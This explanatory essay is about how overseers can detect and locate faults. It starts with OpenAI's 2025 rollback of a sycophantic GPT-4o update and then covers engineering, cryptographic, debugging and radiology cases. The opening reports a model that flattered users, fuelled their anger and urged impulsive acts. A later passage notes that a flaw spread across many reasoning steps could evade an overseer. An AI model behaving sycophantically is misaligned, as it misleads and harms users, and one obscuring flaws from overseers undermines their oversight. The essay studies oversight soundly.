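OpenAI rolled back an AI model in 2025 to deal with a fault in its behaviour. The case is especially relevant to intuitive oversight because some of the company's testers had sensed that something was wrong but hadn't identified what it was.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

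Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on standard sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI also ran safety tests, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy.

Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy in these tests. They had noticed a problem without identifying exactly what it was or what had caused it.

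OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of these subjective impressions. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison likewise thinks the company's biggest mistake was following its automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and other signs had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the harm. On Monday the company began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

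OpenAI had to know what the model was doing wrong, though not why, before it could write better instructions. It could roll back knowing only that the new version was worse than the old one. Before the release, the testers' vague impression would have been enough for the equivalent step of keeping the old version in place.

OpenAI was still working out the cause after the rollback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had restored the old version and was still testing fixes. On 2 May it gave what it called an early assessment, explaining that the update had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had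 been keeping sycophancy in check. If so, testing each change separately could easily have missed the problem, and there may have been no single faulty change to remove.

The conditions for a rollback were unusually good. OpenAI had the earlier version ready, hundreds of millions of people had already used ChatGPT, and the fault came with an update that the company could withdraw as a whole. But the rollback couldn't undo the effects of conversations people had already had with the sycophantic version.

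OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on qualitative impressions, even when the measurements look good. One case isn't enough to show how well this will work. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and each false alarm would delay a useful improvement. Rolling back the update returned users to the old model, without the improvements the company had been trying to make. To keep the update's benefits without the sycophancy, OpenAI would have to work out how the changes had combined to cause it.

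## When does an alarm stop a system without getting it repaired?

An alarm can stop a system safely only if the system has a safe state to stop in. A train can usually stand on the track until someone finds the fault, but the crew of an aircraft in flight has to keep flying until they can land.

On British railways, a fault in a set of points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks, blocks the signals so that no train runs over the points. This prevents a derailment but delays trains. Khan, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 1*, report that the network had 25,000 signalling failures in 1999–2000, causing 760,000 minutes of delay, or about half an hour per failure. Mechanical faults in points caused many of these failures.

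Khan and colleagues also describe an Airbus A321 that developed an intermittent electrical fault at 36,000 feet, between Khartoum and Beirut. Both pilots' instruments flickered or went blank, the left wing dipped by 10 degrees and the aircraft strayed 37 kilometres off course. The pilots had plenty of evidence that something was wrong, but they couldn't stop mid-flight and had to keep flying until they landed, which they did safely.

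Engineers call a system fail-safe if it responds to a fault by moving to a safe state, which usually means stopping. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job despite the fault. (In aviation, "fail-safe" can also describe an aircraft with enough spare parts to survive a failure, which is closer to what other engineers call fail-operational.)

A fail-safe system only has to detect faults. For example, it can run two identical computers and shut down whenever they disagree. To keep running after a fault, it would need a third computer to outvote the faulty one. *Through-Life Maintenance Cost of Digital Avionics* (Raza and Ulansky, 2021) notes that an aircraft's electronic systems may contain two or three identical units. A system that keeps running, called fail-operational, needs some fault isolation, but only enough to choose which unit to switch off.

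A machine can combine both designs. On the redesigned 737 MAX, for example, MCAS is fail-safe, but the aircraft keeps flying without it.

### Hubble's month in safe mode

On 13 June 2021, the payload computer that controls the Hubble Space Telescope's scientific instruments halted. It stopped sending its regular "keep-alive" signal to Hubble's main computer, which responded by putting the instruments into safe mode. According to NASA's recovery log (2021), the telescope and its instruments were healthy. But the missing signal showed only that the payload computer had stopped, so engineers had to work through the possible causes.

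| Date | Suspect | What engineers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | None yet | Restarted the payload computer | It soon halted again |
| 16–17 June | A worn memory module | Tried to switch to a backup module | The switch failed |
| 23–24 June | The processor, or the hardware connecting it to other parts | Turned on the backup computer and tried many combinations of parts from both computers | Every combination gave the same memory error |
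| Late June to 14 July | The unit that formats commands and data, or the power control unit | Analysed the results of the earlier tests | They pointed to the power control unit |

The June tests failed to restart the computer, but they narrowed the search. It was very unlikely that so many parts had all broken, so the engineers looked for something that could affect all of them.

Hubble's power control unit contains a regulator that supplies a steady five volts and a protection circuit that stops the payload computer if the voltage strays too far. NASA thought either the voltage was wrong or the protection circuit had worn out and become stuck. If the circuit was stuck, a false alarm had shut down Hubble's science, and no command from the ground could reset the circuit. NASA didn't need to know which explanation was right, because switching to the backup power control unit would deal with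 either problem.

The switch was riskier than the earlier attempts because it also required switching several other pieces of hardware. NASA's *Hubble Returns to Full Science Observations and Releases New Images* reports that more than 50 people spent two weeks preparing the procedure and testing it on a simulator. Sending the commands took 15 hours, and the team confirmed at about 11:30 p.m. on 15 July that the switch had worked. Observations resumed on 17 July, 34 days after the halt, and NASA planned to reschedule most of the missed ones.

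Safe mode made this slow, careful search possible because the telescope could wait without coming to harm, but it did not restart the science. Restarting it took a month of isolating the fault, which ended with a "possible cause", and a spare unit to switch to, while the suspect unit stayed on board unrepaired.

### When the workshop finds nothing wrong

In aircraft maintenance, an alarm often gets a unit taken out of service but not repaired. A warning comes on, a mechanic replaces the suspect unit, and a workshop tests the removed one. If the tests don't reproduce the problem, the workshop labels the unit "no fault found" and returns it to stock. Khan and colleagues note that the original alarm often comes with no other diagnostic information.

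The label "no fault found" covers several situations. The alarm may have been false, the fault may be in another part of the aircraft, or the unit may have an intermittent fault, such as a loose connection that opens only when it shakes. For *A research study of no fault found in the Royal Air Force*, Hockley and Lacey (2017) interviewed more than 70 maintenance staff from seven aircraft fleets, who complained that ground tests don't reproduce the vibration, temperature and altitude of flight. Some units, called "rogue units", have faults that nobody manages to find.

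Mechanics also create no-fault-found cases when they replace units without first finding out which one is faulty. If any of three units could be to blame, replacing all three may be faster than finding the bad one, but two healthy units then go to the workshop, where they pass every test. Hockley and Lacey found that this practice was common in the Royal Air Force, and that mechanics had little incentive to stop because the cost fell on someone else. When spares were short, some mechanics replaced whatever part was in stock, so the supply system ordered more of that part instead of the one they needed.

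Raza and Ulansky put the no-fault-found rate for aircraft electronics at 20% to 50%, and cite an overall figure of 45% for the Turkish Air Force. The broadest recent cost estimate comes from an April 2019 US Department of Defense memo, quoted in Field Service USA's *Lockheed Martin's Solution for Intermittent Fault Detection*. It reports that up to half of the electronic components entering maintenance can have no fault found, and that these cases cost about $3 billion a year and left equipment unavailable for a total of more than 278,000 days. NCMS's *Wiring Issues Solved at NSWC Crane* gives a Pentagon team's estimate of $2 billion a year, mostly due to intermittent faults.

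These figures are rough, partly because people avoid the label. Royal Air Force staff often believed it was under-recorded, and some wrote phrases such as "tested satis" instead, which hid that they hadn't found the fault.

Returning a unit to service can be dangerous if it has an intermittent fault, but is only wasteful if the unit is healthy. Khan and colleagues give the example of a 2005 space shuttle launch that NASA delayed by three weeks because of an intermittent fault in a fuel-level sensor. The sensor was one of four that could shut down the main engines if two of them showed low fuel. NASA returned it to use without ever finding the underlying problem.

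### Halting a computation, and naming the cheat

Cryptographers have defined exactly what a halt guarantees when some participants in a computation may be cheating. In secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their own data. For example, five companies could calculate their average salary without showing each other their payrolls.

If most participants in a secure multiparty computation may cheat, the usual guarantee is "security with abort". Any result that an honest party accepts is correct, but a single cheat can halt the computation and leave the honest parties without a result. Cohen, Doerner and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort from Vindicating Release*, point out that cheats can learn their own outputs before halting the computation. Baum, Orsini and colleagues, in *Efficient constant-round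 mpc with identifiable abort and public verifiability*, add that the cheat can stay anonymous. If the honest parties start again with the same participants, the cheat can halt the computation every time.

*Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, 2015) describes a stronger guarantee, identifiable abort, under which either the honest parties get their result or they all agree on the identity of at least one cheater.

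| Guarantee to the honest parties | Security with abort | Security with identifiable abort |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats learn nothing about their data beyond what the cheats' own outputs reveal | Yes | Yes |
| Any result they accept is correct | Yes | Yes |
| Every run produces a result | No | No |
| After a halt, they can name at least one cheat | No | Yes |

After a halt, the honest parties can expel the cheat they have identified and start again. Each halt therefore removes at least one cheat, so three cheats among five participants can cause at most three halts. If they cause all three, the fourth run must succeed, but it won't include the expelled parties' data. The honest parties also can't take back anything the cheats learned before a halt.

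Identifying a cheater is harder than detecting that someone cheated. Suppose Alice complains that Bob sent her a bad message, and Bob denies it. One of them must be cheating, but the other participants can't tell which, as with the two thermometers.

*Constructing Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Brandt, Maier and colleagues, 2020) handles such disputes by drawing a graph with a line between any two parties in conflict. Honest parties don't accuse each other, so every line has a cheat on at least one end, just as every conflict in the faulty circuit contained at least one broken part. Suppose there are at most three cheats among five participants, and Alice is in conflict with the other four. If Alice were honest, all four would be cheats, which is too many, so Alice must be a cheat.

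Naming a cheat also provably requires more than halting does when security must hold however much computing power the cheats have. Random data shared between pairs of participants is then enough for security with abort, in which the protocol only has to halt, but cryptographers proved in 2012 that it isn't enough for identifiable abort, which also names a cheat. Ishai and colleagues achieved identifiable abort by giving all the participants related random data before they start. According to Cohen and colleagues, protocols that name a cheat perform substantially worse in practice than those that only halt.

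### When people stop responding

Most alarms rely on people to respond, and people may stop responding if the alarms are usually false. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) reported four experiments on how people respond to alarms, with 256 participants in total. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant while an alarm flagged containers that might be faulty. They could send a flagged container for reworking or let it pass, but they couldn't check whether the alarm was right. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The researchers varied this share by changing only how often containers were faulty, and kept the alarm equally sensitive in every group.

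In the groups where at least 70% of alarms were true, 16 of the 21 students responded to almost every alarm. In the groups where half or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to almost every alarm.

Ignoring the alarms was often sensible. Students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, and when only 10% of alarms were true, a student who ignored them all would be right 90% of the time. Ignoring alarms would be a much worse policy at a real plant, where missing one dangerous fault can do far more harm than checking nine false alarms.

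In the second experiment, 80 other students could check each alarm before deciding what to do. A check took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. Students in the groups with the fewest true alarms now checked almost every alarm, and nobody in those groups ignored as many as 90%. When only 10% of alarms were true, the students made the right decision 98% of the time. Checking took time away from their other task. The three groups in which half or fewer of the alarms were true completed about 19% less of it than the equivalent groups in the first experiment.

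The third experiment almost doubled the time needed to check an alarm, but only three of its 60 participants ignored more than 80% of the alarms. The fourth added another task, and the benefit of checking did depend on how much other work people had. The participants were students playing for small sums, so the exact percentages may not apply to a real control room. Still, the results suggest that people will tolerate many false alarms if they can check them quickly and reliably.

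Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, advises that people usually keep responding to public warnings if they understand why an earlier one was false. So someone has to diagnose the alarm as well as the system it monitors. After repeated false alarms from an evacuation siren in Carnation, Washington, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she thought this was probably the wrong decision.

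An alarm that nobody can explain may also lose out to measurements that look good, as the GPT-4o testers' unease did.

### What a halt buys

A halt limits the damage and gives people time to look for the cause and make the fault less dangerous. In 2013, airlines grounded the Boeing 787 after its batteries overheated and, in one case, caught fire. Khan and colleagues report that the aircraft returned to service before investigators had identified the precise cause. Boeing had improved the insulation between battery cells and put the batteries in steel boxes designed to contain a fire and vent the smoke, so another overheating battery would be less likely to endanger the aircraft.

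Analysts put the cost of waiting at £393 million for Boeing alone. Pressure to restart grows the longer a halt lasts, whether or not anyone has found the fault.

If nothing depends on an AI continuing to run, an overseer who stops it because its reasoning seems wrong can keep a bad conclusion from being used, but she still doesn't have a good one. Like the honest parties after an ordinary abort, she can ask for another attempt, but it may go wrong in the same way.

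## Can repeated alarms locate a fault?

Repeated alarms can locate a fault if someone can run the same test on different parts or versions of the system. Each test gives only a yes or no, but together the answers narrow down where the fault is.

### Halving the search

Suppose a program has stopped working because of one of the 1,024 changes its developers have made since the last working version. The manual for Git, a widely used program that stores every version of a project's files, describes a command called bisect that finds the faulty change by binary search. The developer names a version that works and one that doesn't, and Git picks a version about halfway between them to test. If the version after change 512 fails, the faulty change is among the first 512; otherwise, it is among the last 512. Each test halves the number of possible changes, so ten tests are enough for 1,024 changes,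 because 2^10 = 1,024, and 20 are enough for a million.

The developer only has to recognise whether each version works, and doesn't need to understand the program. Like the technician with the faulty circuit, she can also choose what to test next. But her search assumes that the fault, once introduced, stays in every later version.

### Testing many samples at once

Group testing can find several faults and, unlike binary search, doesn't need the suspects to be in order. Dorfman (1943) proposed it in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* for screening US military recruits for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood from several men and tests the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group. If the result is positive, the laboratory tests each man separately.

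If a fraction p of the men are infected and each group has n men, the expected number of tests per man is

1/n + 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1/n is each man's share of the group test, and the remaining term is the chance that his group tests positive and he needs his own test. When 1% of men are infected, groups of 11 are best, and 1,000 men need about 196 tests instead of 1,000. When 15% are infected, the best group size is three and the saving is only 28%. At 30% the saving almost disappears, so the method is worthwhile only when faults are rare.

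Dorfman left testing errors out of his calculation and assumed that the syphilis test would detect infected blood even when it was heavily diluted. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, point out that a large number of healthy samples could dilute the signs of infection so much that a test that works on a single sample misses them in a group.

### Finding two changes that fail only together

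Dorfman's method assumes that one infected sample is enough to make a group test positive. In software, though, two changes that are harmless alone can cause a failure together. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) introduced delta debugging, a method that can find such combinations.

In one of Zeller's examples, a program has eight changes and fails only if it includes both change 3 and change 6. The method tests each half of the changes. If both halves work, it searches one half at a time while keeping the other half in place.

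| Test | Changes included | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Works | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Works | The failure needs changes from both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5–8 | Works | 1 and 2 are not enough |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5–8 | Fails | The culprit in the first half is 3, 4 or both |
| 5 | 3 and 5–8 | Fails | It is 3 |
| 6 | 1–4 and 5, 6 | Fails | The culprit in the second half is 5, 6 or both |
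| 7 | 1–4 and 5 | Works | 5 is not enough |
| 8 | 1–4 and 6 | Fails | It is 6 |

Zeller's table stops after test 7. Test 8 confirms that the failure doesn't also need change 5. Eight changes can form 256 combinations, but eight tests were enough. Even if the failure had needed all eight changes, the method would have taken only 14 tests.

Zeller shows that the method finds a minimal set of changes that causes the failure, under three conditions. Adding changes must never make the failure go away, there must be only one such set, and every combination of changes must give a clear result when tested.

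The last condition often fails in practice, as Zeller found when a new release of GDB, a tool for finding bugs, stopped working with his program DDD. The release contained 178,000 changed lines, which his software grouped into 8,721 changes. Most of the first 457 tests gave no result, since a program built from an arbitrary selection of changes often won't compile or run. Test 458 narrowed the cause to 36 changes, and 12 more tests reduced it to one. The search took 48 hours. Keeping related changes together cut it to 289 tests and 20 hours.

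The failure was caused by a change in the wording of a GDB message, from "Arguments" to "Argument list". The new wording was better English, but DDD couldn't interpret it. The search located this change but didn't show which program to alter. Zeller reversed the change in GDB to get DDD working again, and a later upgrade made DDD accept the new wording.

### A vague alarm can lead to a different fault

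Delta debugging can also shrink the input that makes a program fail. It needs only an automated test for whether the failure is present, according to Saarland University's page on the method. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) applies it to a crash in the Mozilla web browser. The original bug report involved 95 user actions and a web page of 896 lines. In 35 minutes, 139 tests reduced these to three actions and one line.

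The number of tests needed depends heavily on how cleanly the input divides. If only one of 1,000 elements causes the crash, and it always does, the method needs at most about 20 tests. In the worst case it needs about a million.

Zeller and Hildebrandt also fed random characters to several programs and shrank the inputs that made them crash. At first they counted any crash as the failure. One input for a text-formatting program shrank from 1,000 characters to two, but those two characters caused a different crash from the original. When they counted only crashes in the same place, 60 characters remained.

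An overseer who can only tell whether something seems wrong could be misled in the same way. As she narrows the text down, she might settle on a clumsy but harmless sentence instead of the flaw that first bothered her.

### When the alarm is sometimes wrong

A binary search can't recover from a wrong test result, because it then discards the half that contains the fault. If each test is right 72% of the time, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.72^10, or about 4%.

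A searcher can make each result more reliable by repeating the test and going with the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority of 25 repeats is correct 99.0% of the time, and a search that needs ten tests grows to 250. The chance that all ten majorities are correct is still only 91%. Raising it to 99% takes 45 repeats of each test, or 450 in total.

| Method, with tests that are 72% accurate | Number of tests | Chance of finding the right change among 1,024 |
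|---|---|---|
| Each test once | 10 | 4% |
| Majority of 25 repeats | 250 | 91% |
| Majority of 45 repeats | 450 | 99% |
| Adaptive search | About 125 on average | 99% |

*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes the adaptive method. It starts by giving every change the same probability of having caused the fault, then tests the version that divides the total probability in half. If that version seems to fail, the earlier changes' share of the probability rises from 50% to 72%, and the later changes' share falls to 28%. The method then tests the version at the new halfway point. Because it never rules a change out, later tests can correct for an earlier wrong result.

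Gretta and Price quote a formula from 1974 for the average number of tests. With n suspects, tests that are right with probability q, and an acceptable chance δ of ending at the wrong suspect, it is

(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂(q/(1 − q))) / C

C is the amount of information in each answer, 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). A perfect test gives one bit, and a test that is right 72% of the time gives about 0.145. For 1,024 changes and a 1% chance of error, the formula gives (10 + 6.64 + 1.36) / 0.145, or about 125 tests.

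Both methods assume that a test is equally reliable everywhere, but a gradual fault is hardest to judge near the point where it starts. Gretta and Price designed an algorithm for such cases that finds a position close enough to that point, not necessarily the exact one. In their experiments with a billion possible positions, plain repetition needed 2.3 times as many tests as the algorithm.

### Why rereading doesn't count as repeating

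Repeating a test, like resending a damaged message, helps only if the errors vary from one attempt to the next. When a person rereads the same text, many of her errors will stay the same, because she remembers her earlier verdict and the text still contains whatever misled her the first time.

Suppose a reader consistently misjudges 20% of texts, perhaps because they use an unfamiliar method that always looks suspicious to her. She judges each of the others correctly 90% of the time, and random lapses of attention cause the remaining errors. Her overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Rereading can correct the lapses, but it cannot raise her accuracy above 80%. If a search needs ten such judgements, and the texts she consistently misjudges occur independently, the chance that she gets all ten right is at most about 11%, even if she reads each text 25 times.

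Asking other people to judge the same text helps to the extent that each of them is misled by different things. Twenty-five readers with the same training may all miss the same flaw. The overseer can also ask the AI to write out its reasoning again, but any flaw in the new text may be in a different place, so her verdict on it does little to help her find where the first text went wrong.

### Judging a fragment by a sense of the whole

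Even a reader who makes no random mistakes may struggle to judge part of an argument. Each test in a Git search runs a complete version of the program, but an overseer who cuts a 1,000-step argument in half has to judge a fragment that wasn't written to stand alone.

Her unease may depend on the argument as a whole. For example, she may feel that the conclusion is too strong for the assumptions, but the assumptions are in the first half and the conclusion in the second. Or step 100 may rely on a result from step 900, which itself relies on step 100, so the argument is circular but neither half is circular alone. False alarms are also likely, because the second half will use terms and results that it doesn't explain, and may seem wrong even if it is sound. The overseer has to assume that a sense that works on the whole argument also works on a part, whereas Dorfman had to assume that a test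 that worked on a single sample would also work on a group.

She can avoid some of these problems by always starting from the beginning. She reads steps 1 to 500, decides whether anything seems wrong so far, and then reads a longer or shorter opening section. If the flaw is in step 700, every opening section that extends that far contains it, as binary search requires. But this works only if her unease begins when she reaches the flaw. If it begins when she reads an implausible conclusion, every shorter section will seem fine and the search will lead her to the last step. A writer who wants to mislead her could also spread a flaw across so many steps that no section seems wrong.

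Another option is to keep the system whole and vary how it was made. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI could in principle have trained complete models with different combinations of the changes and asked its testers to talk to each one and judge it, as they had with the update itself. Delta debugging would suit this problem because OpenAI suspected that the changes had done harm in combination. But every test would require training another model.

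### How engineers found Voyager 1's fault

Engineers can sometimes find a fault faster by getting more detailed information from the system than by repeating a yes-or-no test. NASA did this with Voyager 1, a spacecraft now more than 24 billion kilometres from Earth.

On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data. It was still receiving commands, but its transmitter was repeating a pattern of ones and zeros. NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer* reports that the team ruled out other possibilities and traced the problem to one of the three onboard computers, which packages data for transmission. Restarting that computer didn't help. Commands and replies each took 22.5 hours to arrive, so ten yes-or-no tests, each depending on the last, would have taken about 19 days.

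On 1 March 2024, the team sent a command they called a "poke". It prompted the computer to try different sequences in its software, in case one of them could get around a corrupted section. The reply differed from the earlier unreadable signal but still wasn't in the normal format. An engineer decoded it and found that it held the computer's entire memory, according to NASA (2024). The team could then compare it with a copy of the memory from before the fault.

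About 3% of the memory was corrupted, and engineers concluded that a single chip had stopped working. They couldn't tell whether a particle from space had hit it or it had worn out after 46 years, but they didn't need to know that to work around it. They couldn't repair the chip, so they moved the code it had held to other parts of the memory (NASA, 2024). No single space was big enough, so they split the code, adjusted the pieces to work together and updated every reference to their old location. They moved the code for engineering data first, and on 20 April they received readable data about the spacecraft's condition for the first time in five months. *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four Instruments* (NASA JPL, 2024) reports that all four working science instruments were returning usable data again by 13 June.

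The team located the fault precisely enough to work around it, largely because they had a good copy of the memory to compare it with. An overseer checking reasoning that no human could have produced will usually have no correct version for comparison.

### Do fault-locating tools help programmers?

Programmers have tools that turn repeated alarms into a list of suspect lines. One well-known technique, Tarantula, runs many tests on a program and records which lines each test uses. It then scores each line:

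suspicion = F / (F + P)

Each line of code gets a score of F / (F + P), where F is the share of failing tests that use the line and P is the share of passing tests that use it. A line used by every failing test and 20% of the passing ones scores 1 / 1.2, or 0.83. A line used by every test scores 0.5. The programmer checks the highest-scoring lines first.

Researchers often judged such tools by how near the top of the list they put the faulty line. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso pointed out that this measure assumes a programmer who sees a faulty line on its own will understand the bug and be able to fix it. According to ISSTA's *Automated Debugging* (2021), which marks an award for the paper, Parnin and Orso's two user studies found that several assumptions behind the tools did not hold in practice.

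The evidence was limited because the participants were students who worked on only two bugs in two small programs, using a technique that was already nine years old. Xie and colleagues later used 17 debugging tasks and found that this kind of tool could even weaken programmers' ability to detect faults.

Fault-locating tools have improved. Saarland University describes a comparison on 37 real bugs and 37 artificial ones. With statistical methods, which score lines by their appearance in failing and passing tests, a programmer would have to examine an average of 157 lines before reaching the fault. Dynamic slicing, which works back from a wrong result through the lines that influenced it, reduced this to 42. Checking the five most suspicious lines before switching to slicing reduced it to 35. These figures don't measure whether the programmer would recognise the fault on reaching it or know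 how to repair it.

*Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) presents Enlighten, a tool that uses the programmer's feedback to narrow down the possible locations of a fault instead of giving her a finished list. This makes her part of the detector, so the search depends on how well she can judge what the tool shows her.

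## Can experts sense an error they cannot locate?

Some experts can tell that something is wrong without knowing where, but the effect is usually small, and researchers disagree about how often it happens. The most detailed evidence comes from radiologists who view a mammogram for half a second or less.

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well an observer separates faulty from sound cases. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. An observer who guesses scores 0, and one who flags 69% of the faulty cases and 31% of the sound ones scores about 1.

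### Half a second with a mammogram

*A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) includes an experiment with fifteen breast radiologists who had been in practice for 19 years on average. They saw 120 images of single breasts for half a second each. A third of the images showed a subtle abnormality, a third came from healthy women, and a third showed the healthy breast of a woman whose other breast had an abnormality. After each image, the radiologists clicked on a blank outline of the breast where they thought an abnormality was most likely, then rated how abnormal the image had looked.

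The experts separated abnormal images from normal ones with a d′ of 1.16, which corresponds to about 72% accuracy for an unbiased observer. The unreliable tests in the search for a faulty software change had the same accuracy. But the experts' clicks did not land on the abnormality detectably more often than the 6% expected by chance. They could even tell images of the healthy breast opposite an abnormal one from images of healthy women's breasts, with a d′ of 0.59, although neither set contained a lesion.

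Evans and colleagues think that radiologists respond to the texture of the whole breast. In another of their experiments, radiologists did almost as well with only the fine detail of the images (d′ = 0.97) as with the full images (1.06), but badly with only the coarse features (0.26). In a third, radiologists saw only patches covering about an eighth of a breast. Their d′ was 0.33 to 0.40 for patches without a lesion from women who had an abnormality elsewhere, and 1.47 for patches centred on a lesion. A radiologist could therefore probably work out roughly where a lesion was by judging the breast patch by patch, even if she couldn't locate it from a glimpse of the whole breast.

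The ability to sense an error without locating it depends on experience. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) found that 23 students without medical training did no better than chance, even with unlimited viewing time. Unlimited time didn't clearly improve radiologists' first impressions either. A proper examination is much more accurate, and the paper cites a d′ of 1.9 for radiologists who could freely study a set of mammograms.

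### Did the radiologists really not know where?

A score no better than chance can mean that the radiologists had no idea where the lesion was, or that they had some idea but the experiment was too crude to detect it. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, ran a similar test with 12 experienced readers and 160 images, half of which contained a single mass. Half the images showed dense tissue, which makes masses harder to see. A random click would hit the mass 4.4% of the time.

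| Tissue and viewing time | Detection (d′) | Clicks on the mass, when the reader had detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 250 milliseconds | 0.44 | 11% |
| Dense, 1 second | 0.82 | 24% |
| Fatty, 250 milliseconds | 2.39 | 35% |
| Fatty, 1 second | 2.31 | 55% |

The readers located masses better than chance in all four conditions. Many of their wrong clicks were near misses. Allowing a margin of 27 millimetres around each mass raised the score for dense tissue at 250 milliseconds to 20%, compared with 9.1% by chance. Some others landed on a harmless feature, such as a lymph node, which the readers presumably mistook for a mass.

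Lucky guesses can also look like detection without location. Suppose a reader mistakenly flags 25% of healthy images, and flags 8 of the 20 images that contain a mass. Suppose also that she sees where a mass is whenever she truly detects one, and that her other flags are guesses. She then flags 25% of the images whose mass she doesn't see. The 12 images she left unflagged are the other 75%, so there are 16 images whose mass she didn't see, and she flagged four of them by luck. She will probably click in the wrong place on all four.

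The general formula comes from Howe and Webb (2014), in *Detecting Unidentified Changes*, a study of how people notice changes in photographs:

N = Q × P(A − Y) / (1 − P)

A is the number of images with a mass, Y is how many of those the reader flags, P is her false-alarm rate and Q is the chance that a blind click misses. N is then the number of unlocated detections to expect from luck alone. (Carrigan and colleagues print Y − PA in place of P(A − Y), which would count the masses she truly saw instead of her guesses. This is apparently a misprint.)

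In dense tissue, the readers detected abnormalities they could not locate no more often than expected by chance. In fatty tissue, they may have done so slightly more often than chance, but there were too few such detections to test.

The two studies may disagree largely because they used different lesions. Carrigan and colleagues used only distinct masses. Evans and colleagues also used architectural distortions, in which the tissue is pulled out of shape without forming a lump. A reader can hardly click on the right spot when the abnormality has no clear edge. The newer study is also limited, because its readers detected so little in dense tissue that there were few true detections of any kind to examine.

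A later experiment also suggests that a glimpse gives some information about location. Carrigan, Curby and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, showed 26 radiologists a chest X-ray for a fifth of a second, followed by a faint grey dot. The radiologists only had to press a key when they saw the dot, but they were faster when it appeared on the same side as a nodule (a small growth in the lung), because the nodule had drawn their attention.

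### Images with nothing to find

Near misses can't explain a detection when there is no lesion to locate. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues showed 23 readers 200 mammograms for half a second each. Forty of the mammograms came from women who were diagnosed with cancer two years later, though the images showed no visible sign of it.

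The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a reader rates a random image from the cancer group as more abnormal than a random image from a healthy woman. Guessing gives 0.5. The median reader scored about 0.81 on visible cancers, 0.65 on healthy breasts opposite a cancer, and only 0.555 on images with no visible sign of cancer, though 20 of the 23 readers scored above 0.5 on those images. *Detecting the "gist" of breast cancer in mammograms* (Evans, Culpan and Wolfe, 2019) describes a similar signal three years before any localised sign.

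Brennan and colleagues found no sign that their two best readers gave higher ratings to large lesions or to those near the centre of the screen, where the readers were looking. Readers who had only glimpsed a lesion by chance should have rated both kinds higher.

Experts therefore seem to sense something about a breast as a whole that has no particular location. But the signal is weak, and it may indicate future risk more than a fault they have failed to find. Radiologists who detect a distinct lump usually seem to have at least a rough idea of where it is.

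Brennan and colleagues cite studies of ordinary screening in which radiologists called women back because something seemed wrong, but further examination found no cancer. Over the next 3 to 10 years, these women had 1.4 to 6.6 times the usual risk of developing large, aggressive cancers.

### One reader's impression and the average of many

An individual radiologist's first impression is unreliable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023), 39 radiologists rated the same 160 images twice, about seven weeks apart. The intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.31 between different radiologists. The median ICC between a radiologist's first and second ratings was 0.52.

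The average rating of all 39 readers was far steadier, with an agreement of 0.96 between the two rounds, but it could still be wrong wherever the readers shared a blind spot.

A strong impression was more informative than a weak one. The images came in equal numbers from women with cancer, healthy women and two groups who developed cancer later. Among the 20 images each radiologist rated most abnormal, an average of 11 showed cancer and two were normal. Among the 20 rated least abnormal, an average of five showed cancer and four were normal. A strong sense that something is wrong therefore deserves attention, but its absence doesn't justify ending the search.

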